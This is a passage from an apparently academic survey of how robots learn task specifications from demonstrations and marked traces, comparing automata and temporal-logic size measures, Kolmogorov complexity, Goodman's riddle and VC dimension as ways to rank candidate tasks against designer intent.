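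With θ = 1, DISS found much better explanations than a baseline that listed DFAs in order of size. From the two complete demonstrations, it learned both the drying rule and the fatal effect of lava. When it was given the rules about lava and recharging in advance, and only a shortened version of the second demonstration, it found a probable DFA in fewer than six iterations. Still, the learned DFAs differed from the true one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of this to the grid and the planning horizon of 15 steps, which meant that reaching one kind of tile effectively ended the run. Many DFAs that differed in what they allowed after that tile had exactly the same total score. The researchers also point out that if two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in a given environment, demonstrations there cannot distinguish them without strong prior assumptions.

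### One automaton or several

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) keeps the grid, the demonstrations and the search, but writes each task as a conjunction of DFAs, which accepts a trace only if every DFA in it does. Conjunctions can express the same tasks as single DFAs, but they change which tasks have small representations.

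They illustrate the difference with a separate toy example in which an agent has to observe w before x and, in parallel, y before z. Their algorithm learned one small DFA for each ordering, while the smallest single DFA for the whole task has nine states. As with unordered goals, the single DFA needs a state for every combination of stages, and each ordering has three stages, which gives 3 × 3. A temporal formula, like the conjunction of small DFAs, represents each ordering separately. The formula F(w ∧ F x) ∧ F(y ∧ F z) has 11 nodes, five for each ordering and one to join them.

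Several DFAs have no single obvious size. For example, a pair with three states each is neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four. The algorithm therefore returns every combination of state counts that fits the data and that no other fitting combination beats, which is called the Pareto frontier. Inside DISS, however, a conjunction needs one number. For a DFA with m states, f of them accepting, s input symbols and z transitions to a different state, Lauffer and colleagues use

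size = 3 + 2 ln m + 2 ln s + (f + 1) ln m + z (ln s + 2 ln m).

For k DFAs, they add the sizes and subtract (k − 1)(2 ln s + 1) + 2(k − 1) ln m₁, where m₁ is the smallest number of states. They subtract this amount because the DFAs share one description of the alphabet and each state count after the first is recorded only as an increase.

The learned conjunction had three DFAs and captured the demonstrated task exactly. The single DFA from the original DISS paper allowed the agent to visit one kind of tile after visiting another kind, which the task forbids. Both versions took comparable time to learn and needed similar numbers of invented traces, fewer than 60.

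This is the most direct evidence here that notation affects what a learner recovers, because the set of possible tasks stayed the same. But it is limited to one task in one grid, and it compares a new run of a randomised search with a result from an earlier paper. The task also suits the new notation, since its description is already a list of requirements that must all hold. The comparison did not include temporal formulas. If the demonstrations could not settle the rule about the forbidden visit, as with the ties that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe, then the learner using conjunctions got that rule right because the notation favoured it, not because of the data.

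Lauffer and colleagues also ran larger tests on randomly generated orderings, but these measured solving time, not recovery. With ten labelled traces and a ten-minute limit, their algorithm could handle up to 11 DFAs for orderings over two symbols and up to 8 for orderings over four. The ordinary single-DFA learner was faster.

### Six traces that fit both delivery tasks

The delivery tasks from the previous section show how much these objectives can disagree on the same data. Suppose that coffee, mail and parcel go to three different desks, and that every recorded step is a delivery, so the only labels are {a}, {b} and {c}. Relaxed and strict order are then the same task, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)). Handing something over can take two steps. The designer marks six traces:

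- positive: ⟨{a}, {b}, {c}⟩ and ⟨{a}, {b}, {c}, {c}⟩
- negative: ⟨{c}⟩, ⟨{a}, {b}⟩, ⟨{a}, {c}⟩ and ⟨{b}, {c}⟩

Both "any order" and "in order" fit, because each success delivers everything in order and each failure leaves something out. So does "at least three steps", which has nothing to do with deliveries. Here is what each task costs under the measures above:

| Measure | Any order | In order | At least three steps |
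|---|---|---|---|
| States of one DFA | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| DISS size of one DFA | 76.6 | 22.4 | 45.6 |
| DISS size as a conjunction of two-state DFAs | 22.2 | impossible | impossible |
| Program length, in atoms | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Distinct subformulas, as written | 8 | 8 | 3 |

A learner that minimises states rejects the any-order task. Four states are the minimum for this sample, because the empty past, ⟨{a}⟩, ⟨{a}, {b}⟩ and ⟨{a}, {b}, {c}⟩ all need different states. Adding {c} leads to success after the last two of these pasts but not after the first two. Adding {b} and then {c} separates the first two, and adding nothing separates the last two. The in-order task needs only four states, but so do 55,885 other tasks over the three labels, including "at least three steps". Minimising states therefore does not single out the in-order task.

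The DISS size singles out the in-order task. A DFA with four states needs at least three transitions between different states, one into each state other than the initial one. For this sample, those three must read a, then b, then c. Any further transition or accepting state adds to the size, so the in-order task's DFA is the only smallest one. The DFA for "at least three steps" also has four states, but it changes state on every label until it accepts, which takes nine transitions.

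If conjunctions are allowed, the any-order task splits into one two-state DFA per item, and its size drops from 76.6 to 22.2. That is slightly smaller than the in-order task, which no conjunction of two-state DFAs can express. A two-state DFA that accepts every in-order run, but not every run, can only check whether some label from a fixed set has occurred. "Coffee before mail, and the parcel at any time" also fits the traces and is smaller still, with a size of 22.1 as the conjunction of a two-state and a three-state DFA. These differences are tiny and depend on the encoding. With base-2 logarithms, the any-order conjunction is smaller than the coffee-before-mail one.

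In DISS, a task's size determines its prior probability, so a task that is larger by d starts out less probable by a factor of e^d. The in-order task therefore starts about 4 × 10^23 times as probable as the any-order task with single DFAs, but the odds are nearly even with conjunctions. A designer who used single DFAs and wanted the items in any order would need demonstrations that overcome that ratio, although the task and the robot are the same in both cases.

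A formula learner has no reason to choose between the two delivery tasks, whose formulas tie, but it would return neither from these six traces. "At least three steps" is X X *true*, with three nodes, and no formula with one or two nodes fits. More traces help, but slowly:

- After a new failure, ⟨{a}, {b}, {b}⟩, the formula X X c ("parcel at the third step") fits, again with three nodes.
- After a new success, ⟨{a}, {a}, {b}, {c}⟩, that formula fails, but X X F c ("parcel at the third step or later") fits with four.
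- After another failure, ⟨{a}, {a}, {c}⟩, that one fails too, but X F(b ∧ F c) fits with six. It asks for mail and then the parcel, with something before them.

Allowing for sensor errors makes shortcuts even easier. If one truth value in each trace may be wrong, as in the method of Fahim and colleagues with k = 1, the single-node formula a ("coffee at the first step") fits the original six traces. Both successes begin with coffee, and in each failure that begins with coffee, that first reading could be the error.

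None of the added traces helps determine whether order matters. Every in-order run is also an any-order run, so any failure that rules out the in-order task also rules out the any-order task. A designer who wants to allow any order has to show an out-of-order success, and one who wants a fixed order has to show a complete but out-of-order delivery that fails.

### Where the two tasks lead to different behaviour

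Suppose the robot starts at one end of a corridor, with the parcel desk one step away, the mail desk two and the coffee desk three. A robot that has learned the any-order task delivers to each desk as it passes and finishes in three steps, with the trace ⟨{c}, {b}, {a}⟩. A robot that has learned the in-order task goes to the coffee desk first and delivers to the other two on its way back, which takes five steps.

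The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the designer wanted any order, the in-order robot wastes two steps but still succeeds. If the designer wanted coffee first, the any-order robot stops after three steps and has failed. The stricter task isn't always safer, because if the coffee isn't ready, the in-order robot can't make progress on the rest of its task, while the any-order robot can deliver the mail and the parcel in the meantime.

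In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) start from this last problem, which they describe in factories where robots follow a fixed sequence. In one test, a robot arm learned from nine human demonstrations to build two stacks of two blocks each. The learned automaton allowed exactly the six orders that preserve the order within each stack. When the camera did not detect the yellow block, the robot changed its plan twice and worked on other steps first.

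Their learner creates one state for each set of sub-goals that some demonstration has completed, and it joins demonstrations that pass through the same set. From the orders a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, for example, it also infers a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, because both demonstrations complete a and b first. It has no preference for small automata, so it can learn that any order is allowed only from the demonstrations. With three sub-goals, it accepts all six orders only after it has seen all six. With four, it needs at least 12 of the 24.

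Baert and colleagues also gave the same demonstrations, already converted into sequences of sub-goals, to a SAT-based DFA learner and to a learner of temporal formulas from positive traces. The DFA learner ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals, and the formula learner did not find the correct specification even for simple tasks. These results are weak evidence about the two notations, because a timeout doesn't show which task the DFA learner would have returned, and they give no recovery rates for either method. The samples also contained only successes. A one-state DFA that accepts everything fits any such sample, as does the formula *true*, so the outcome depends heavily on what each method adds to plain minimisation. Neither this comparison nor the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues measures how often automaton and formula learners recover the intended task from the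 same traces.

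## Whether simplicity can be made independent of language

The six delivery traces lead learners to different tasks because each learner measures size in its own notation. Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt at a measure that doesn't depend on notation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a universal computer, which can run any program written for any other computer. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea separately in the 1960s. For a task, the string can be the transition table of the task's smallest DFA, with the states numbered in a fixed order.

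### The invariance theorem

The shortest program still depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the complexity of x in U. The constant depends on U and V but not on x. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, sketches the proof. Write an interpreter for V as a program in U, and put it in front of the shortest V-program for x. The result is a U-program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

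The constant c is negligible for very long strings, and Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, reports that many people therefore consider Kolmogorov complexity intrinsic to an object. But the invariance theorem does not make the rankings by state count, edge count and formula length agree.

One reason is that these notations are not universal languages. Neither a transition table nor a temporal formula can contain an interpreter for the other, so the proof doesn't apply to them. No constant could bound the translation gaps anyway, because they grow with the task.

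A universal language can hold interpreters for all three notations, so a task's complexity in that language is at most the length in bits of its shortest description in any of them, plus the length of that notation's interpreter. This removes the enormous gaps but doesn't settle which of two closely related tasks is simpler. For example, a fixed set of extra instructions can turn a program for the any-order task with n goals into one for the strict-order task, or the reverse, by running the program, reading off n and printing the other task's table. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant, however large n becomes. One universal language can rank the any-order task as simpler for every n, and another can reverse that ranking.

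The constant also matters more for small tasks. Moving from U to V can lengthen one task's description by c bits and shorten another's by c bits, so the theorem guarantees that two tasks keep their ranking only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. Suppose a universal language assigned relaxed order 27 bits and strict order 33, the lengths of their formulas in the ten-symbol code. Their ranking would be guaranteed only if c were below three bits, which is hardly enough for an interpreter. Even a difference of 132 bits, like the one between the transition tables for any order and strict order, guarantees the ranking only if c is below 66.

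There is also a practical obstacle, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general (Scorzato 2012, *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*). A learner therefore has to use the shortest description it can find.

### Replacing one proposition

A language includes its propositions as well as its operators. One could keep LTLf's operators but replace the proposition b ("the robot is at the manager's desk") with d, which means "exactly one of a and b holds". This loses no information, because b holds when exactly one of a and d does. In the new vocabulary, the label {a} becomes {a, d}, {b} becomes {d}, {a, b} becomes {a}, and {} stays the same. The conversion is the same whether or not c holds, so the eight old labels correspond one to one to eight new ones.

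State counts do not change, because a DFA treats labels as unrelated letters and the conversion only renames them. Edge counts and transition-table lengths stay the same for the same reason. Formula lengths do change. In the old vocabulary, "eventually b" is F b, with two nodes, and "eventually exactly one of a and b" is

F((a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b))

with nine. No shorter formula exists, by the same argument as for the odd-number task. In the new vocabulary the second task is F d, with two nodes, and the first needs nine. Guard sizes trade places in the same way, at 1 and 7.

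This can change what a learner concludes from the same runs. If ⟨{}, {b}⟩ and ⟨{b}, {}⟩ are successes and ⟨{}, {}⟩ is a failure, both tasks fit. But a robot that stands at the desk with coffee throughout succeeds at the first task and fails at the second.

| Basic propositions | Length of "eventually b" | Length of "eventually exactly one of a and b" | Shortest formula that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
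| a, b, c | 2 | 9 | "eventually b" |
| a, d, c | 9 | 2 | "eventually exactly one of a and b" |
| b, d, c | 2 | 2 | a tie between the two |

The tie in the last row illustrates a general result. With b, d and c as basic propositions, the label {b} becomes {b, d}. Swapping the names b and d then leaves all three traces unchanged but exchanges the two tasks, so a rule that looks only at the form of expressions, and not at which proposition is which, cannot prefer either task. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves that a language with this symmetry exists for any two hypotheses and any body of evidence without special logical relations between them. He concludes that the evidence can favour one hypothesis over the other only if something besides the evidence already treats some properties as special.

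The state count cannot separate these tasks because it gives no proposition a special role. A measure that stays the same under every renaming of the eight labels can distinguish the tasks "eventually f" only by how many labels make f true. In seventy of these tasks, f is true on exactly four labels. They include "eventually a", "eventually b", "eventually exactly one of a and b" and "eventually an odd number of the three propositions hold", and any such measure must assign all seventy the same size.

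Counting distinct subformulas, as Neider and Gavran do, gives a small invariance theorem for this change of vocabulary. To translate a formula, replace every b with (a ∨ d) ∧ ¬(a ∧ d). However often b occurs, this adds at most five distinct subformulas, namely a, d, a ∨ d, a ∧ d and ¬(a ∧ d). So the smallest number of distinct subformulas for any task differs by at most five between the two vocabularies, whereas the syntax tree grows by seven nodes for every occurrence of b. A difference of five can still reverse which task is simpler, since "eventually b" goes from two distinct subformulas to seven while the other task goes from seven to two.

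### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in the middle of the twentieth century. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), a thing is grue if it is examined before some chosen future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Until t, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second statement implies that an emerald first examined after t will be blue.

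Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the starting vocabulary. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" means "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time. The definitions of b and d are symmetrical in the same way.

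Unlike d, grue depends on time, and this affects the size of automata. Let g be a proposition that holds during the first ten steps when the robot is at the desk, and from the eleventh step on when it is not. If g replaces b, a DFA for "eventually b" has to track whether ten steps have passed. It needs eleven waiting states, one for each number of elapsed steps from zero to nine and one for ten or more, plus a state for success. The replacement raises the state count of "eventually b" from 2 to 12 and lowers that of "eventually g" from 12 to 2. So although renaming labels cannot change the state count, the count does depend on vocabulary once a proposition's meaning varies over time.

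A labelling function can report d from the current step alone, but it needs memory to report g because it must count to ten. If the size of the task includes the labelling function, then for a robot with an ordinary location sensor, the counter adds to that size when the robot's propositions include g but not when they include b.

Goodman's own solution relied on how people have used a language in the past, rather than on form, memory or the length of anything written in it. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched predicates. By this standard, "the robot holds coffee" is preferable to "exactly one of two things is true of the robot".

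### The trivialisation argument

Replacing a proposition makes one task simpler at the expense of another. The trivialisation argument makes any chosen task the simplest of all. David Lewis gave a version in 1983 for theories of nature, which Wheeler quotes. Given any theory, introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in a world where the theory holds. The whole theory then shrinks to "everything is F". For tasks, the argument runs as follows:

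1. Some task T is consistent with the marked traces.
2. For any language L that can express T, there is a language L′ that writes T as the single bit 0 and writes every other task as a 1 followed by its code in L.
3. In L′, T is the simplest consistent task.
4. Neither the traces nor the rule "choose the simplest" gives a reason to use L and not L′.
5. The same is true of every other consistent task, so the rule by itself favours none of them.

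If T is "get coffee, but not in exactly seventeen steps", a learner that uses L′ picks it over "eventually a". Every other task is only one bit longer in L′ than in L, and L′ is universal if L is. The invariance theorem still holds, but an interpreter for L′ written in L has to contain a description of T, so the constant c grows with the length of that description. Wheeler makes the same point about Lewis's predicate, which can make c as large as anyone wants. Muhlstein extends the argument to whole rankings. For any ordering of a finite set of hypotheses that fit the data, some universal language ranks them in that order.

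Adding one proposition to the labels can reduce state count, edge count and formula length all at once. Let σ hold at a step when the trace up to that step belongs to T. Then T is "σ at the last step", which takes an automaton with two states and four edges, or the three-node formula G F σ, no matter how complicated T was. The numeric reward machines of Levina and colleagues are a useful, limited case, because their labels supply the count of boxes.

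Premises 1 to 3 are facts about traces and codes, so any reply has to deny premise 4. Lewis replied that the basic terms must refer to natural properties, a privileged class that includes green but not grue. Titelbaum answers that this leaves a learner no better off. The evidence does not directly show which properties are natural, so the learner would have to infer this, and to do so it would already need to know which properties to treat as special. Wheeler also cites Bas van Fraassen's objection that scientists would not regard it as bad news if someone found a simpler and more informative theory in terms that were not natural.

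Wheeler's own proposal is that a scientist who works in language A should compare the length of the best theory in A with the length of a rival theory in B plus the length of a program that translates B into A. By this measure, L′ has no advantage for someone who works in L, because the single bit for T must be counted together with the full description of T. A new term can still shorten the total. If a designer's tasks mention "exactly one of a and b" twice, writing it out both times takes 16 nodes. Defining d once takes nine nodes, including its name, and using it twice brings the total to 11.

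The complexity added by defining a proposition depends on which propositions the designer treats as basic, though. If those are a and d, the definition of b adds complexity. Wheeler accepts this because he wants to explain how scientists with different vocabularies can compare theories, and each of them can do so by their own standards. Two learners with different vocabularies can therefore each have good reason to keep their own ranking.

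### Requiring measurable terms

Scorzato argues that premise 4 fails for realistic theories because the basic terms have to be measurable. His main example is a small ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table, where tiny differences in the starting position soon lead to very different paths. In ordinary coordinates, the laws of motion take about 35 characters to write, plus a few for the shape of the table. In coordinates ξ that label every later state of the ball by the state it started from, the law is just "ξ = constant".

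But nobody can measure ξ after a few bounces. If a ruler is accurate to a millimetre, a millimetre-wide interval of ξ corresponds to many separate slivers of the table, each too thin to detect. A physicist could keep the ordinary measurements and add formulas that connect them to ξ, but those formulas get longer with every bounce. The alternative is to introduce new basic measurements for each later time. Scorzato counts the definitions of measurable terms as part of a theory's length, so either way the full theory is much longer than the original.

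In 2012 Scorzato conceded that this does not apply to simple cases such as grue, which anyone can measure. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato 2025) defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and have the same measurable quantities at the same precision. It proposes that a single direct measurement always gives a value with a connected range of error around it. Near time t, a small uncertainty about the time splits the result of a grue measurement into two separate ranges, so grue is not directly measurable with the same precision as colour. Long after t, nobody can tell whether an emerald is grue without a record of when someone first examined it.

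For tasks, this requirement rules out the worst tricks. A sensor that reads only one time step cannot report σ, which depends on the whole run so far, or g, which depends on a clock. A designer who wants either one has to describe the memory that produces it, which cancels the saving.

It does not exclude d in general. Suppose a corridor lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If a and b mean that the first and second switches are up, then d means that the lamp is on, which is the easiest of the three to observe. Whether b or d is the better basic proposition depends on the equipment. The delivery robot can sense a and b and would have to compute d, while a robot with a light sensor and a view of the first switch would have to compute b. If two sensors are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently, a third proposition that is true when exactly one of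 the sensed propositions is true will be computed wrongly 9.5 per cent of the time.

Measurability is therefore a reason, independent of taste, to prefer one set of propositions. But once the propositions are fixed, DFAs, symbolic automata and temporal formulas all use the same labels. All three meet the requirement, so measurability gives no reason to rank tasks by one rather than another.

### Measuring classes of tasks

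For the reasons above, Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, measures the simplicity of whole classes of hypotheses rather than single ones, using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a class of tasks, this is the size of the largest set of traces such that, however the traces are marked, some task in the class fits the marks. It depends on which tasks are in the class, not on how anyone writes them.

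The six tasks "eventually f" whose guard is a single literal have VC dimension two. The tasks F a, F ¬a, F b and F ¬b mark the one-step traces ⟨{}⟩ and ⟨{a}⟩ in all four ways, and six tasks can't mark three traces in all eight ways. The full set of 254 tasks "eventually f" has VC dimension seven, because for every way of marking seven of the eight one-step traces, there is an f that fits.

With ten propositions, the difference between notations is much larger. By the same argument, the two-state tasks have a VC dimension of at least 1,023. The tasks expressed by formulas of up to nine nodes have a VC dimension of at most 37, because there are so few such formulas. A limit of two states therefore allows far more tasks than a limit of nine nodes.

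Low dimension has a definite benefit. Suppose a learner picks the task in its class that makes the fewest errors on the traces it has seen. To come within ε of the lowest error rate that any task in the class achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of traces proportional to

(VC dimension − log δ) / ε²

This guarantee assumes that the traces come independently from one fixed source, which fails when a designer picks instructive examples by hand. It also does not ensure that the class contains a good task. Sterkenburg treats that as a matter of prior knowledge, which limits how small a class the learner should choose.

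The robustness does not extend to the choice of class. If d replaces b, the six tasks with single-literal guards again have VC dimension two, but they now include "eventually exactly one of a and b" and no longer include "eventually b". Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that any other class with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Learning is fast in a small class because the class is small, whether or not its members look simple.

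### The counting limit

However, the number of short codes limits the trivialisation argument. There are only 2^s codes of exactly s bits, so no language can give s-bit codes to more than 2^s tasks. Counting the empty code, there are 2,047 codes of ten bits or fewer, so a language can write at most 2,047 of the 130,304 two-state tasks over three propositions this briefly, or about 1.6 per cent. L′ shortens the code for T by lengthening the code for every other task, and a language that gave short codes to a hundred chosen tasks would have to lengthen others too.

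Premise 4 is plausible when someone picks T first and then builds L′ around it, but much less so when the language is fixed first and the tasks had no part in its design. If five two-state tasks are drawn at random, the chance that all five have codes of ten bits or fewer is at most about one in a billion. A language that gives all five such short codes has something in common with the source of the tasks. A language built for "not in exactly seventeen steps" would almost certainly fail this test.

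The limit applies equally to all languages, so it doesn't identify the right one. Changing the basic propositions from a and b to a and d changes which tasks get short codes, but not how many. Fixing a language in advance therefore assumes something about which tasks will come up, and that assumption can be wrong. Testing that assumption for DFAs, symbolic automata and temporal formulas requires tasks that designers wrote without any of the three in mind.

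## Whether one ranking can be said to track designer intent

A ranking tracks designer intent if, across many designers and tasks, the task the designer wanted usually ranks as simpler than the unintended tasks that fit the same traces. This is a statistical claim, so one example, such as a coffee errand, can't confirm or refute it. A ranking may also track intent for designers who write checklists but not for those who write step-by-step procedures.

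The strength of a preference also matters when a learner turns sizes into probabilities, as DISS does. Suppose that, for the six delivery traces, every designer wants either any order or a fixed order. One way to score a learner is by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the task the designer wanted. With single DFAs, the loss is almost zero if the designer wanted a fixed order and about 54 if the designer wanted any order. With conjunctions of DFAs, it is between 0.6 and 0.8 in both cases. Single DFAs therefore have a lower average loss only if fewer than about 1.5 per cent of designers want any order. None of the experiments with learners measured that percentage.

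Without such measurements, the case for a ranking has to rest on other grounds.

### State count as the canonical measure

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the task itself determines the minimum number of states a deterministic automaton needs, and renaming the labels does not change that number. This seems to be a reason to trust the state count over the other measures.

The state count measures the memory needed to check a run while reading it from left to right, which can differ greatly from how hard the task is for a designer to intend. "Visit these ten places" needs 1,024 states, though it is an easy goal to have. Only two states are needed for the much stranger goal "Eventually an odd number of these ten propositions hold".

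The state count also isn't the only canonical measure, because the same theorem applies to automata that read runs backwards. An automaton that reads forwards needs 12 states for "coffee at the tenth step" and 1,024 for "coffee at the tenth step from the end". One that reads backwards needs 1,024 for the first and 12 for the second. Both counts are properties of the task and don't change under renaming, but they rank these two tasks in opposite orders.

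A defender can reply that robots act forwards in time, and that designers have practical reasons to want tasks that are easy to check and learn. If two tasks would serve equally well, a sensible designer may pick the one with the smaller automaton. This connects the state count with intent, but only where the designer is otherwise indifferent, since someone who needs all ten deliveries wants them just as much when the automaton is large.

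### The designer's own notation

A designer who thinks in temporal formulas presumably considers short formulas first, and one who draws automata presumably considers small automata first. A learner could therefore measure size in the designer's own notation, so no single ranking would have to be right for every designer.

The difficulty is finding out what that notation is. In *A note on complexity in efficient communication analyses of semantic typology*, Mollica (2024) shows how much can depend on the Boolean operators alone. The table gives formula lengths for two conditions on the propositions p, q, r and s:

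| Condition | With "not" and "or" | With "or", "exclusive or" and "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| r and s hold, and p does not | 8 | 9 |
| either p holds or at least one of q and r does, but not both | 15 | 5 |

Putting F in front of each formula adds one node everywhere, so the corresponding "eventually" tasks also change places.

Psychologists have asked whether they can recover a person's operators from behaviour. Mollica reports a study by Carcassi and Szymanik that compared 420 sets of Boolean operators. An experiment has a modest chance of recovering the operators if it follows a person's guesses throughout learning. It can't distinguish two languages that rank all concepts in the same order, but a learner that needs only the order doesn't need to distinguish them either.

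Even when the notation is known, designers may write formulas that don't mean what they intended. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports on students and researchers translating between English and temporal logic over infinite traces. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), a later study by several of the same researchers, compares finite and infinite traces. Its participants included people at a research symposium on LTLf and some of their colleagues. The first three rows below come from the earlier study and the rest from the later one.

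| Group | People | Wrong formulas for English sentences | Wrong descriptions of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students in a logic course, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| Students in a course that uses LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| Students in a course that uses LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| LTLf symposium, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
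| Engineering students, before a lecture on the logic | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| Engineering students, after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than describing them, and designers have to write formulas.

Many of the mistakes concerned "until". About half of the 2021 students, and nine of the eleven in 2022, read φ U ψ as if ψ might never happen. Others thought that φ had to become false when ψ became true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, set this last reading beside the standard one as two options for what the formula could mean. Here is what each reading does to ¬b U a, "get coffee before ever visiting the desk without it":

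| Reading of ¬b U a | Correct formula | Length | States | ⟨{a}⟩ | ⟨{}⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | ¬b U a | 4 | 3 | success | failure |
| coffee may never come | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b | 8 | 3 | success | success |
| the robot must be at the desk when the wait for coffee ends | ¬b U (a ∧ b) | 6 | 3 | failure | failure |

A designer who holds the third reading has a four-node formula in mind, but the correct formula for the task they want, as written here, has six nodes. Minimising formula length then favours the standard reading over the designer's. The four marked traces from the first delivery example fit both readings, so they wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. The state count is the same for all three readings.

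Even specialists can misread temporal formulas. Greenman and colleagues give G(red) U ¬red as a common mistake and call it unsatisfiable. By the definition of U, however, it is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, because ¬red already holds and G(red) never has to.

Neider and Gavran sought small formulas on the grounds that people understand them more easily. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, understood specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to the temporal operators. For each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win a game of capture the flag and, if not, whether no plan could satisfy it or some satisfying plan could lose.

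On average, the participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three answers. Neither the number of symbols, which ranged from 17 to 49, nor the depth of the syntax tree significantly predicted correct answers. Length may still affect understanding, because every specification was longer than the formulas for our three-item deliveries, and the questions tested reasoning about the game as well as reading. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

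Training seems to help. The 2023 students in the table's LTLf course got 92 per cent of a set of infinite-trace questions right before they answered the LTLf questions. A designer who marks traces also never has to write a formula, so misreading "until" can't affect the marks. But that designer's notation is presumably English or a mental picture, and neither has an agreed measure of size.

### The language that best compresses known specifications

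Someone could collect many specifications and choose the language in which they are shortest overall, instead of asking individual designers. The counting argument in the previous section supports this, because a language that gives short codes to a large, independent collection probably has something in common with the collection's source.

A small example shows how a collection can change a ranking. Take the ten-symbol language for temporal formulas and add an operator ≫, where φ ≫ ψ means F(φ ∧ X ψ). The strict-order task for three items becomes

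a ≫ (b ≫ F c)

with six nodes instead of ten. Each symbol now takes 3.46 bits instead of 3.32, because there are eleven symbols to choose from. Strict order falls from 33.2 bits to 20.8, while any order and relaxed order rise from 26.6 bits to 27.7. If more than about 8 per cent of a large collection are strict-order tasks and the rest are the other two kinds, adding ≫ saves space overall. Strict order then goes from the longest of the three to the shortest.

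The source of a collection can bias the ranking. A library of temporal specifications contains only formulas that someone managed to write. It can't include "an even number of steps", which temporal logic can't express, and it probably includes few tasks whose formulas would fill a page. Compressing such a library would make temporal logic look good whatever designers want. Collections of English sentences can have the same bias. Greenman and colleagues, for example, chose only sentences that temporal logic can express, since they weren't studying the limits of the logic. A library also preserves the mistakes in its formulas, and the surveys by Greenman and colleagues suggest that these could be numerous.

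Better collections seem possible. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that many systems, even safety-critical ones, have no formal requirements until late in testing. Researchers could look for plain-language requirements written before then, have several people translate each one into every notation, and check the translations against example traces. They could then choose a language using half the collection and test that choice on the other half.

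The test would also need to include the unintended tasks that fit each designer's traces, because a language that shortens the descriptions of the intended tasks may shorten those of the unintended ones even more.

### Agreement between notations

Perhaps a task that ranks high in every notation deserves trust, even if no single notation does. "Eventually a" is a good candidate, with two states, three edges and a two-node formula. Scientists often reason this way when several imperfect instruments give the same reading.

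The six delivery traces are a counterexample. "At least three steps" fits them with the fewest states and the shortest formula. Its four edges are also the minimum, because each of the four states needs at least one outgoing edge. The task therefore comes first or ties for first in all three rankings, although it has nothing to do with coffee, mail or parcels.

Agreement among the three measures is weak evidence because they aren't independent. They use the same propositions and the same division of time into steps, and counting steps is simple in each. Adding notations would help only if they differed in these respects. Even a large number of notations wouldn't settle the question, since someone has to choose which to include. A majority vote among Mollica's 420 sets of operators, for example, would depend on how many sets happen to contain "exclusive or".

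Disagreement between rankings is more useful than agreement. If a fixed order is simpler by state count but allowing any order is simpler by another measure, the learner should ask the designer whether the order matters.

### Asking instead of ranking

The four candidates from the first delivery example need only two questions:

| Does ⟨{b}, {a}⟩ succeed? | Does ⟨{a, c}⟩ succeed? | Task |
|---|---|---|
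| yes | yes | F a |
| yes | no | F a ∧ G ¬c |
| no | yes | ¬b U a |
| no | no | F(a ∧ b) |

The designer doesn't need to know any of the formulas. One question about ⟨{c}, {b}, {a}⟩ is enough to tell whether they mean any order or a fixed order.

But there are infinitely many candidates, so the learner still needs a ranking to decide which ones to compare. Suppose it always compares the smallest tasks that fit and asks about a trace on which they differ. Under each of the three rankings, only finitely many tasks over a fixed set of propositions are no larger than the intended one. Each correct answer eliminates at least one wrong candidate, so the learner eventually settles on the intended task if the notation can express it.

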